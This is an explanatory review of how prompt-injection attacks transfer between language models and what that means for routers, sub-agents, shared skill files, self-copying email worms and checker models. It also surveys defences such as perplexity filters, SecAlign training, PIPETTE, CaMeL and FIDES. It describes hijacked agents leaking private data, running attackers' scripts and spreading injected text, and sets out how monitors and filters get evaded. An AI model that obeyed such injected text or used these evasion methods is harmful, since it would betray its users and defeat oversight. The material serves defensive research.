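Researchers usually test an attack on one model at a time, but many products use several. An email that can hijack only one of them may fail because a different model reads it. Whether using several models makes a product safer depends on how they divide the work and how often the same attack succeeds against all of them.

### How one product comes to use several models

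Developers often use several models to save money, because strong models are expensive and many requests are easy. A router is a program that scores how difficult each request looks, then sends the easy ones to a cheap model and the rest to an expensive one. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, name several companies that sell routing as a service, one of which advertised savings of up to 98%. Other products use a cascade, which tries the cheapest model first and moves to a more expensive one if the answer looks inadequate.

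Developers also use several models for reasons unrelated to cost. If one provider's service fails, the software may fall back on another company's model. A main agent may hand parts of a task to sub-agents that run on different models, with one reading web pages and another writing code. A second model may check the first model's proposed actions before the software carries them out. Some coding assistants let users pick the model. Providers sometimes replace a model with a newer version under the same name, and users may not notice.

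An attacker who emails such a product doesn't know which model will read her message. If model $i$ handles a share $w_i$ of requests and her text succeeds on it with probability $p_i$, her overall chance of success is

$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Suppose three models each handle a third of the requests, and an attacker has practised on one of them until her email works on it 30% of the time. If the email never works on the other two, her overall chance of success is 10%. If it works equally well on all three, her chance is 30%, and she no longer needs to know which model will read it.

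She could instead put a separate instruction for each model into the same email. She would then have to practice on every model, and the instructions might interfere with one another, as suffixes sometimes did when Zou and colleagues joined them.

### Influencing which model answers

An attacker may also be able to change which model receives a request. Shafran and colleagues looked for short strings that would make a router send any query to the expensive model. Such a string might let someone get better answers than they had paid for, or run up another company's bill. Readable instructions to treat the query as complex did not work well, so the researchers used an automated search that changed one token at a time and kept the version the router scored as most difficult.

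On the four open routers attacked directly, the strings moved between 73% and 100% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the cheap model to the more expensive one. On a set of multiple-choice questions, strings built against one of these routers moved between 16% and 82% of such queries on the other three, depending on the pair of routers.

The researchers then tried the same 40 strings on commercial services. On Unify, the strings moved 79–91% of the queries and multiplied the bill by about 1.7. On NotDiamond, they moved only 15–21%. That figure is based on about 13 queries, because the service already sent most of the 72 test queries to the strong model. On OpenRouter, nine strings sent every query to GPT-4o and the other 31 had no effect.

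This is good evidence that optimised strings can transfer between systems from different developers. But diverting a query is much easier than hijacking an agent, because the string only has to push a score past a threshold, not make an agent call a particular tool with the right details. The open routers had also all learned from the same reference queries, which may explain some of the transfer between them.

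Someone who wants to hijack an agent would usually prefer that it use the weaker model. Suppose attacks hijack one model 0.5% of the time and another 8.5% of the time, the lowest and highest rates in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. If a router sends 90% of requests to the first model and 10% to the second, the overall rate is 1.3%. A string that changed the split to 20% and 80% would raise it to 6.9%. This could work only if the router read the attacker's text, and many routers may score the user's request alone. Shafran and colleagues mostly sent queries to the stronger model, and they left for future work whether rerouting helps other attacks succeed.

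### When a second model helps

Suppose an attack hijacks each of three models with probability 0.1. The failures are independent if an attack's success on one model doesn't change its chances on the others. They coincide if every attack that works on one model works on all three. The table gives the risk to the product under four designs.

| Design | Independent failures | Coinciding failures |
|---|---|---|
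| Any one of the three models can act alone | 27.1% | 10% |
| One model, picked at random, handles the request | 10% | 10% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 10% |

The first row might describe three sub-agents that read the same web page and can each send email. The attacker needs only one of them to obey, so with independent failures she has three chances:

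$$1-(1-0.1)^3=0.271$$

If the failures coincide, an attack that fails on one model fails on all of them, and the risk falls to 10%. The last row might describe three models that must all approve a payment. The attacker succeeds with probability $0.1^3=0.001$ if the failures are independent, but the second and third models add no protection if the failures coincide. Transfer therefore removes the benefit of redundancy, but it doesn't raise every risk.

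These figures keep each model's risk fixed at 10%. In practice, transfer may also raise the risk on models the attacker never tested, as with the earlier email that works on all three models. A product whose sub-agents can each act alone could then become less safe overall.

Most real pairs of models fall between the two extremes. For two models that each fail with probability $p$, let $t$ be the chance that an attack works on the second, given that it worked on the first. Then

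$$\Pr(\text{both fail})=pt,\qquad \Pr(\text{at least one fails})=2p-pt$$

If $p=0.1$ and the failures are independent, $t$ is also 0.1. Raising $t$ from 0.1 to 1 increases the chance that both fail from 1% to 10% and reduces the chance that at least one fails from 19% to 10%.

The experiment on web agents by Korgul and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much real models' failures overlap. Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, 72 also worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7. If a product had clicked a button only when both models chose to, 11.4% of all the attacks in the experiment would have worked, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5 alone and 2.6% if the two models had failed independently. Adding Claude would have stopped only eight attacks. The most useful second model, Llama 4 Maverick, would have stopped 21, perhaps only because it was bad at using websites.

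A checking model might do better than this, because judging another model's action is a different task from using a website. It may notice that an email has nothing to do with the user's request, even if it would have sent the same email had it been the agent. But it can also make the same mistake as the agent, and using another company's model may not prevent this.

### Models that make the same mistakes

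*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often different models give the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

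When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or, on the larger leaderboard, had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

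Kim and colleagues then used some models' answers to grade the others. Each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it shared some of their wrong answers and counted those as correct. A model that checks an agent's work could approve the agent's mistakes for the same reason.

The study is only indirect evidence about attacks, since nobody was trying to deceive the models. The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, but the redundancy arithmetic depends on how often both fail at the same time. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the agreement between accurate models, since they would cause two models to be marked wrong for giving the same true answer. The results from web agents are closer to what a developer needs to know, though they cover only six models.

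### Many customers at once

The same arithmetic applies to many companies that each use one model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest in a region that grows only one crop, and computer security researchers have long used the same comparison.

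Suppose an email has a 10% chance of hijacking the assistant at each of 1,000 companies, so the average number of victims is 100. If the failures are independent, the number will usually be between about 80 and 120, but if they coincide, it will be either zero or 1,000. Transfer makes a very large incident possible here without changing the average.

Monoculture is a more serious problem against attackers than against accidents, because an attacker can test emails on her own account until one works before she attacks anyone. If all 1,000 assistants fail on the same emails, testing ten gives her a 65% chance of finding one that hijacks them all. If their failures are independent, an email that worked on her own account still has only a 10% chance at each company.

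Kleinberg and Raghavan's main result is that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms take turns to hire, and each can use either its own judgement or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Yet when both use it, the firm that hires second gets the next candidate on the same ranking instead of one chosen by an independent judgement, and both firms can end up worse off than if neither had used the algorithm.

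The result depends on firms competing for the same candidates, so it doesn't apply directly to hijacked assistants. But each company has a similar incentive to buy the most resistant model available. If they all do so, the average number of successful attacks probably falls, but any attack that works on that model can be used against all of them.

Firms that share a system don't necessarily make less accurate decisions, according to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). In the paper's comparisons, a shared service that combined several algorithms did slightly better than each firm using a different one. A shared security service could similarly require several models to agree, but the benefit would depend on those models falling for different attacks.

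Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how often different systems fail the same person, such as an applicant whom every employer rejects. They divided the observed rate at which all the systems fail together by the rate expected from independent failures:

$$H=\frac{\Pr(\text{all systems fail})}{\prod_i \Pr(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}$$

If the models failed independently, $H$ would be 1. In the example with three models that always fail together, $H$ is $0.1/0.001=100$. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the web-agent experiment, it is about 4.4.

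Bommasani and colleagues expected systems that share components to fail together more often. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt for particular tasks) gave mixed results. Systems failed together more when developers trained only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged foundation model than when they fine-tuned the whole model.

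If attacks follow the same pattern, two products that send different instructions to the same closed model will share more weaknesses than two products built on separately fine-tuned copies of an open model. Fine-tuning doesn't remove all the shared weaknesses, since the altered images that Zhang and colleagues built on Qwen2-VL also worked on models that other developers had fine-tuned from it.

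### Skill files, tools and repositories

Some attack texts reach many models because people share the files that contain them. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a job such as turning a report into a PDF. People publish skills for others to install, and an attacker who publishes a poisoned one can't control which model will read it.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) poisoned pairs of skills that an agent would normally use one after the other. The first skill makes the agent leave a harmless-looking note among the user's files. The second contains the instruction to run the attacker's script and gives the note as the reason. An auditor who checks each skill separately may therefore miss the connection.

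The researchers' program, CoordPoison, wrote the poisoned skills, ran them on a source model and revised the ones that failed. It attempted only cases where poisoning the second skill alone had failed on the source model. It succeeded in 76% of these cases on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 51% on GLM-5.3-Flash and 44% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then tried the successful attacks on two other models. The table compares these attacks with those of SkillJect, an earlier method that poisons only one skill, on the same cases.

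| Source model | CoordPoison on MiniMax-M3 | SkillJect on MiniMax-M3 | CoordPoison on GPT-5.5 | SkillJect on GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.47% | 64.84% | 96.88% | 93.75% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 95.19% | 74.04% | 96.15% | 53.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.57% | 72.62% | 92.86% | 76.19% |

These transfer rates are among the highest in any study of agents, and every target came from a different developer than the source. Like those in Dziemian and colleagues' rerun, they cover only attacks that had already worked on a source model.

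Much of the success in the first row also seems to have had little to do with DeepSeek. A version that poisoned one skill had failed on DeepSeek in all of these cases, yet SkillJect, a similar attack, succeeded in 94% of them on GPT-5.5. That model seems to have run almost any script a skill called for. On the cases from GLM, by contrast, CoordPoison did far better than SkillJect, so using two skills clearly helped there.

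All the agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which loads skills the same way whichever model it uses. The experiment is therefore good evidence about changing the model inside one product, as when a user picks another model from a menu, but weaker evidence about products that load skills differently.

One model could also, in principle, write the note and a replacement model act on it later. When Wu and colleagues ran the two skills in separate sessions on the source models, the attacks succeeded between 61% and 95% of the time, more often than in a single session. They used the same model for both sessions, however, so they did not test a change of model.

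Tool descriptions spread in a similar way, and the malicious tool that Zhou and colleagues built worked on models from several developers. Code repositories also spread this way, because every coding agent that opens one may read the same comments and documentation. In all three cases the attacker writes one text, and the number of downloaders she can harm depends largely on how well it transfers between models.

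### Text that copies itself

An attacker may not need a shared file if hijacked agents pass her text on. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an email that spreads this way and named it Morris-II, after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. It targets assistants that store incoming mail and retrieve old messages when drafting new ones. When an assistant retrieves the malicious email, the model reads instructions to add private information to the draft and to copy the instructions themselves into it. The recipient's assistant then stores the new message, and the process can repeat.

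Transfer determines whether such an outbreak grows. If each hijacked assistant writes to $c$ contacts who also use assistants, and the copied text hijacks each of those with probability $t$, the average number of new cases per case is

$$R=ct$$

With five contacts per case, the threshold for growth is a transfer rate of 20%. At 50%, each case produces 2.5 new ones, and the fifth round of infection contains about 98 cases. At 10%, each case produces 0.5, and the outbreak dies out after an average of two cases, including the first.

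An outbreak can grow even if the text works on only one model family. Suppose two of the five contacts use the same model as the sender, and the text works on that model 80% of the time and never on the others. Each case then produces 1.6 new ones on average. Triggers that work within only one family could therefore spread widely if the family is popular enough. The formula overstates growth later on, because many contacts will already have received the text.

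Cohen and colleagues tested their email on an assistant they had written, using real messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. With 20 old messages in the model's context, about one in five replies both leaked information and copied the text. In a separate test, they passed the text along chains of 20 employees. By the end of the chain, it still worked nearly 100% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, and the same email worked on models from three companies.

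But the test made retrieval easy. Each mailbox held only 101 messages, so the assistant retrieved about a fifth of them, while a real mailbox may hold thousands. The email also began with a paragraph about Enron, so it resembled the other messages. The tests along chains assumed that every assistant retrieved the email. Each chain also used a single model throughout, so these tests do not measure spread through a mixture of models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the work shows that such a worm is feasible, but nobody has observed one spreading on public email systems.

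In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested agents that keep notes in files and reread them on a schedule. A message in a shared chat channel makes an agent save the attacker's text in one of these files. When the agent next reads the file, it posts the text to the channel, where other agents save it. Without further help from the attacker, the text passed along chains of three agents in each of three open-source frameworks, and along one chain that crossed between frameworks. Agents often summarise messages before passing them on, and an optimised string would be unlikely to survive a summary, so the researchers had a language model revise the text until its meaning survived rewording.

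When Zha and Wang compared models, the same text succeeded every time on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that the problem lies mainly in how the agents work, not in any particular model. Testing two inexpensive models makes this conclusion hard to establish, because a more resistant model might ignore the instruction to save the text.

A worm could also spread without transfer. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that carried its own language model through a closed test network and worked out a new way into each computer. It read published warnings about three software flaws that became public after the model's training had ended, and used them to exploit those flaws. The program broke into ordinary software instead of hijacking other people's assistants, but a worm could use the same approach to write a new email to hijack each assistant.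 The outbreak's growth would then depend on how well the attacking model adapts, as supporters of the third view would expect.

### Incidents involving several companies' agents

Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several cases where one technique affected agents from different companies. Most were demonstrations by researchers. In most cases the products shared a design, which is different from one text working on several models.

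*PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) describes a flaw that the security company Aikido found in automated workflows on the code-hosting sites GitHub and GitLab. Some of these workflows run an agent whenever someone reports a problem or proposes a change, and put that person's text into the agent's prompt. If the agent also has access to passwords or can edit the code, a stranger may be able to misuse the agent. Aikido found the pattern in workflows that used Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference.

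Aikido counted at least five Fortune 500 companies exposed to the flaw, but the count doesn't show that anyone had exploited it. In eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*, Aikido's researchers call their work a "real-world demonstration". Google fixed its repository within four days. Claude Code and Codex require write permissions by default, which a stranger would lack, though CyberScoop reports Aikido's claim that simple commands can override this requirement.

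Daelman told CyberScoop that the flaw is rooted in the architecture of most AI models. It does depend on models confusing data with instructions, but the workflows' most obvious common feature is that they give a stranger's text to an agent with valuable permissions. To demonstrate transfer, Aikido would have needed to show that the same text hijacked all four agents.

In a second set of demonstrations, the attacks reached each product the same way, but their text did not have to transfer. Between October 2025 and February 2026, according to besthub.dev's *Prompt Injection Threat*, the researcher Aonan Guan reported similar weaknesses in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot agent. All three read attacker-controlled text on GitHub, but Guan wrote different attacks for different products. According to the software company Tenki, the attack on Claude was in the title of a proposed code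 change, while the attack on Gemini used a fake section of trusted content.

Businesses have used a related technique on real users. Microsoft (2026) found companies planting recommendations in AI assistants' memories through links that open an assistant with a pre-filled prompt. A user may click a button to summarise a page, but the prompt also includes an instruction to remember the company favourably. The Decoder reports that Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days, and describes one website with separate buttons for six assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot.

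This comes closest to a real attack that works across model families, but it is weak evidence of transfer. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time. The prompt also arrives as if the user had typed it, so the attack doesn't depend on the model mistaking a stranger's text for the user's. The technique mostly exploits prompts in links and lasting memory, two features that the products share.

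News coverage can blur these differences. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) attributes four attacks that researchers published in July 2026 to one shared flaw. In one, a browser extension faked a mouse click to make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's email. That attack contained no adversarial text, so it is not evidence about whether such text transfers between models.

None of the published accounts of these cases describes an optimised string. Attackers have little reason to search for one while they can use ordinary sentences, which don't require access to a model's weights or much computing power to write. But an attacker who had an effective string would have little reason to reveal it, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that nobody has used one.

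## Which defences hold against attacks that transfer

The 2023 attack on commercial chatbots showed that blocking known attack texts gives little protection, because an attacker can easily generate replacements. Other defences try to stop a whole class of attacks, such as all unreadable strings, or to limit the damage an agent can do whatever text it reads. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, so a low success rate against old attacks is weak evidence that a defence works.

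### Filters for unlikely text

Most optimised strings are gibberish, and a language model can measure this. It gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and a filter averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities over a text of $n$ tokens:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The text's perplexity is $e^{L}$. The filter blocks anything above a threshold, which the developer sets high enough to let nearly all ordinary text through.

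A short string can get past such a filter when it is inside a long email. Suppose an email has 180 ordinary tokens with an average score of 3, plus a 20-token string with an average of 9. The whole email averages 3.6, which may look normal. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore also tested a windowed filter, which scores each short stretch of text separately and uses the highest score, here 9. When the researchers changed the GCG search to favour likely text, its strings almost always passed the whole-text filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one.

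In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) tested similar filters on attacks meant to make Gemini leak private data, such as a passport number. A windowed filter caught about 90% of unreadable triggers and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless emails. A filter also caught 90% of the strings they built on Gemma 2, an open model, and transferred to Gemini 1.5 Pro. But two of their three attack methods produce ordinary sentences. Their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with a perplexity filter.

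A stricter threshold for the perplexity filter doesn't solve this problem, because a fluent attack can be more predictable than real text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) compared adversarial documents with real ones that a question-answering system might retrieve. Among financial texts, average perplexity was 11.4 for the adversarial documents and 20.1 for the real ones, so a filter strict enough to block the attacks would also have blocked most of the real documents.

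Developers can instead train a classifier to recognise injections by their meaning. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one called PromptGuard on an agent running on Qwen3-4B. PromptGuard stopped every attempt by two simple attacks, but an attack that named the agent's tools still succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 42% with no defence. PromptGuard also discards the whole of any email it flags. Under attack, the agent completed the user's task 26% of the time with PromptGuard and 44% without it.

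Perplexity filters take little compute and work well against optimised strings, but those strings rarely transfer between model families. The filters miss the plain-language attacks that do transfer.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

SecAlign is a training method that shows a model thousands of simulated injections. In one example, the user asks for a recipe, the data contains the name of a dish, and someone has added a question about the history of yoga to the data. The preferred answer $y_w$ is the recipe, and the rejected answer $y_l$ is about yoga. Training minimises

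$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w)-r(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $r(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measures how much more likely the training has made the answer $y$ to the input $x$. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to the original. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely and the yoga answer less likely.

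Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that the original method made models much worse as agents. Llama-3.3-70B completed 59.8% of users' requests on AgentDojo's simulated tasks before the training and 6.2% after it. In training, the simulated injections had always come at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction it read. In an agent, that instruction is often the user's request, and the model gave no response.

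The researchers fixed this by placing about half of the injections at the start of the data and by using the model's own answers as examples. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%, and the agent completed 84.5% of requests, more than the undefended model did. Only this version of Llama showed that increase. On Qwen3.6-27B, attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, and task completion fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

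None of the training examples involved agents, so the models had learned something more general than a list of known attacks. But the training doesn't stop every attack. In a test without tools, GCG strings built directly against the defended 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 98% before the training. The RL-Hammer attacker, trained mainly against GPT-4o, succeeded 70% of the time on a model defended in this way, so attacks developed mainly on another model family can also get past the training.

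Google trained Gemini 2.5 on stronger attacks. Shi and colleagues used automated attackers to find triggers that worked on Gemini, generated a safe response to each one, and trained the model to give those responses. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The researchers then ran their attackers against the new model. The table gives the success rate of the best trigger each attack method found.

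| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search (unreadable) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Actor-critic (readable) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| TAP (readable) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |

The two models differ in more than this training, so the training may not explain the whole change. Still, Gemini 2.5 resisted unreadable strings far better than readable ones. TAP, in which one model repeatedly rewrites an attack, almost always succeeded with the calendar tool.

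Triggers built on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time when replayed on Gemini 2.5. The training therefore protects better against triggers that attackers carry over from an older model than against those they write for the new one.

As a second defence, the researchers followed the untrusted text with a warning to Gemini 2.5 not to reveal private information. This cut TAP's success rate with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. However, such a warning could also stop the assistant from sharing a passport number with a travel agent when the user wants it to.

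### Thousands of attacks that use the same few ideas

Training on more attacks doesn't always produce a safer model. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported that agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests from a study by He and colleagues.

The researchers compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and a similar program called PISmith. Each attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs, each combining a user request with an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained separate copies of the model on the two collections, using either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on examples of correct behaviour. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B.

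They then tested the retrained agents on 40 new pairs, using three kinds of attack that the training had not included. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack succeeded most often. The last column is for a third attacker, which they designed to find more varied attacks.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on more varied attacks |
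|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

RL-Hammer and PISmith differ substantially only in the first row, with 11 and 19 hijacked tasks. In the other rows, they differ by one or two tasks out of 40. The results compare two retrained agents, so they don't show that retraining was worse than doing nothing. They are good evidence that a larger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

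The researchers attribute this to many of the attacks being near-duplicates. Once an attacker model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse the trick with different wording. To measure this, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies. Another language model scored how well the list explained a separate set of attacks, from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.2, and the score for PISmith stopped rising early in its training. The third attacker reached about 0.6. Nobody has checked these scores against human judgement.

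The third attacker did better because its training included a reward for new strategies:

$$r=s\,(1-e)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $e$ is how fully the strategies already found explain the attack. A reworded copy of a familiar attack has $e$ close to 1 and gets almost no reward. This attacker also collected the most attacks, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of variety and quantity.

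The complete method, PIPETTE, also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Before this training, the stronger of two attacks that could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on 17.5% to 92.5% of the 40 pairs, depending on which of three models it targeted. After the training, such attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the pairs on any of the three. However, the attacks came from a model with only four billion parameters, and a stronger attacker might succeed more often. Gemini 4 Argon also looked almost perfectly robust until a stronger model attacked it.

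### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The software around the model can limit what an injection achieves even when the model follows it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague. One email contains an instruction to forward a password-reset message to the attacker. An ordinary agent reads all three emails before choosing its next action, so the attacker's instruction is in its context when it chooses.

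CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has a second model summarise them, and sends the result to Priya. Ordinary software runs the program. The second model reads the emails but has no tools, so if it follows the attacker's instructions, it can only return a bad summary. The program has no step that forwards a password-reset message, and the attacker's text can't add one because it never reaches the planning model.

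A fixed program works less well when the next action depends on what an email contains. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model choose one action at a time. The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. For the same request, FIDES works as follows:

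1. The planning model calls the email tool. The software stores the untrusted text in variables and shows the model only their names.
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of the variables. The software stores the summary in a new variable, which it also labels untrusted.
3. The planning model asks to send the new variable to Priya. The software checks that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it, then inserts the summary and sends the message.

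The planning model can also open a variable and read an email directly. The software then treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as sending messages.

Labels also carry over when the agent combines data. If $R_1$ is the set of people who may read one email and $R_2$ is the set who may read another, the software can require that any text based on both go only to recipients $S$ for whom

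$$S\subseteq R_1\cap R_2$$

If Priya and Tom may read the first email, and Tom and Ana may read the second, only Tom may receive a summary of both. The summary counts as trusted only if both emails are trusted.

Suppose the user instead asks the assistant to add a meeting to her calendar if any of the emails requests one. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, then show that answer to the planning model. The attacker might change a no to a yes, but can't fit an instruction to forward a password into a one-word answer. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their main experiments because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them.

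### What the limits cost

Costa and colleagues attacked agents running on GPT-4o with text that named the agents' tools. The table gives the number of successful hijacks, after the researchers corrected some errors in the automatic scoring, and the share of users' tasks that each agent completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful hijacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Team chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
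| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every hijack even without the variables. The variables let the planning model finish more tasks without reading untrusted text. Even so, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four domains, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o using the variables badly, and a stronger reasoning model, o1, raised completion on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because the checks forbid the agent from following instructions in a file even when the user asks it to.

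In tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 1.7% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.5% to 1.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. When there was no attack, the Qwen agent completed 57.7% of tasks with CaMeL and 61.9% without it, while the Llama agent completed about as many either way. These small models failed many tasks even without CaMeL, so the defence might reduce task completion more for a more capable agent.

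Unlike filters and training, these designs don't depend on recognising an attack. Even an email that hijacks every major model can't add a step to CaMeL's program, so it makes little difference whether the email was developed using Qwen or written for GPT-5.5.

### When the data itself is false

An attacker can still supply false information. In the summary task, her email could make the second model leave out a separate message about a contract deadline. The assistant would use the right tool and send the summary to the right person, but the summary would be wrong. In the calendar task, she could choose the meeting's time and guests.

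Payments are a harder case. If the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from the invoice, which the attacker may have written. A developer can require every detail of a payment to come from a trusted source, but then the assistant can't pay a new supplier. Payment details on a bill are also the kind of text that GPT-5 was more likely to obey in Hofer and colleagues' tests, so the attacks that remain possible resemble ones that already work on strong models.

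FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against the malicious tool that Zhou and colleagues built, or protect agents that load poisoned skill files as if their operators had written them. It depends, too, on someone labelling the data correctly.

### A different model as checker

Text that deceives an agent may also deceive a checker built by another company, so limiting what the checker reads may help more than using a checker from a different developer.

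Shi and colleagues tested two checkers, one that examined the retrieved email for signs of an attack and one that received only the user's request and the agent's response. If the user had asked for a summary and the agent was about to send a message, the second checker could flag the mismatch without identifying its cause. The researchers found this checker to be the strongest of the defences they tested, even against attackers who adapted to it.

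The checker also has weaknesses. If the user asks the assistant to forward work emails and the attacker changes only the address, the action looks plausible. An attacker can also try to make the agent copy text addressed to the checker into the action. The researchers did not measure how often the checker blocks legitimate actions.

The results for ShieldGemma, the checker that read the emails, also suggest a risk when a checker is related to the model an attack was built on. ShieldGemma, which is related to Gemma 2, detected 96–98% of attacks built directly on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 47–60% of those built on Gemma 2 and transferred to Gemini. The attacks built on Gemma 2 may also have worked on ShieldGemma. But more of the transferred attacks may have failed against Gemini, which would have left ShieldGemma with less to detect in Gemini's responses.

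### Sharing attacks between developers

If an attack on one company's model also works on other companies' models, the company that finds it can warn the rest. Gray Swan's competition passed successful attacks on to developers on a large scale. Recent Gemini models resist nearly all of those attacks, though nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from sharing attacks.

The company with the most resistant model has the least to gain from a voluntary exchange of attacks, though it has the most useful ones to contribute. Few of the competition's attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic would have learned little from most of the attacks on other companies' models. Those companies would have learned a great deal from the few attacks that broke Opus, because those transferred best.

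A collection of attacks is also less useful when many of them are near-duplicates. A developer who trained on all 63 of one competitor's nearly identical attacks might gain little more than from training on a few. Developers would benefit more from sharing the strategy behind each attack, a few varied examples, and a list of the models it failed on.

A leaked collection of attack texts would help attackers, especially against downloaded models that nobody updates. A government institute could reduce this risk by keeping the texts and running them on each company's models before release. The companies would learn which strategies worked without receiving every text. These tests wouldn't show how a model responds to attacks that nobody has collected, so they can't replace testing with new attacks.

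### What each view would have a developer do first

A developer who thinks that models share weaknesses would start by testing her model on attacks that broke the strongest rival models. She would also train it on a varied selection of those attacks, exchange findings with other companies, and be wary of relying on another company's model as a checker.

A defender who thinks that triggers mostly transfer only within a model family would first make it harder to experiment on her model. A company with a closed model can look for accounts that send many variations of the same odd email and limit their queries. A company that builds on an open model can't stop attackers from testing triggers on a copy, so it might add a checker model from an unrelated family. Both could use a perplexity filter to catch many of the optimised strings that transfer.

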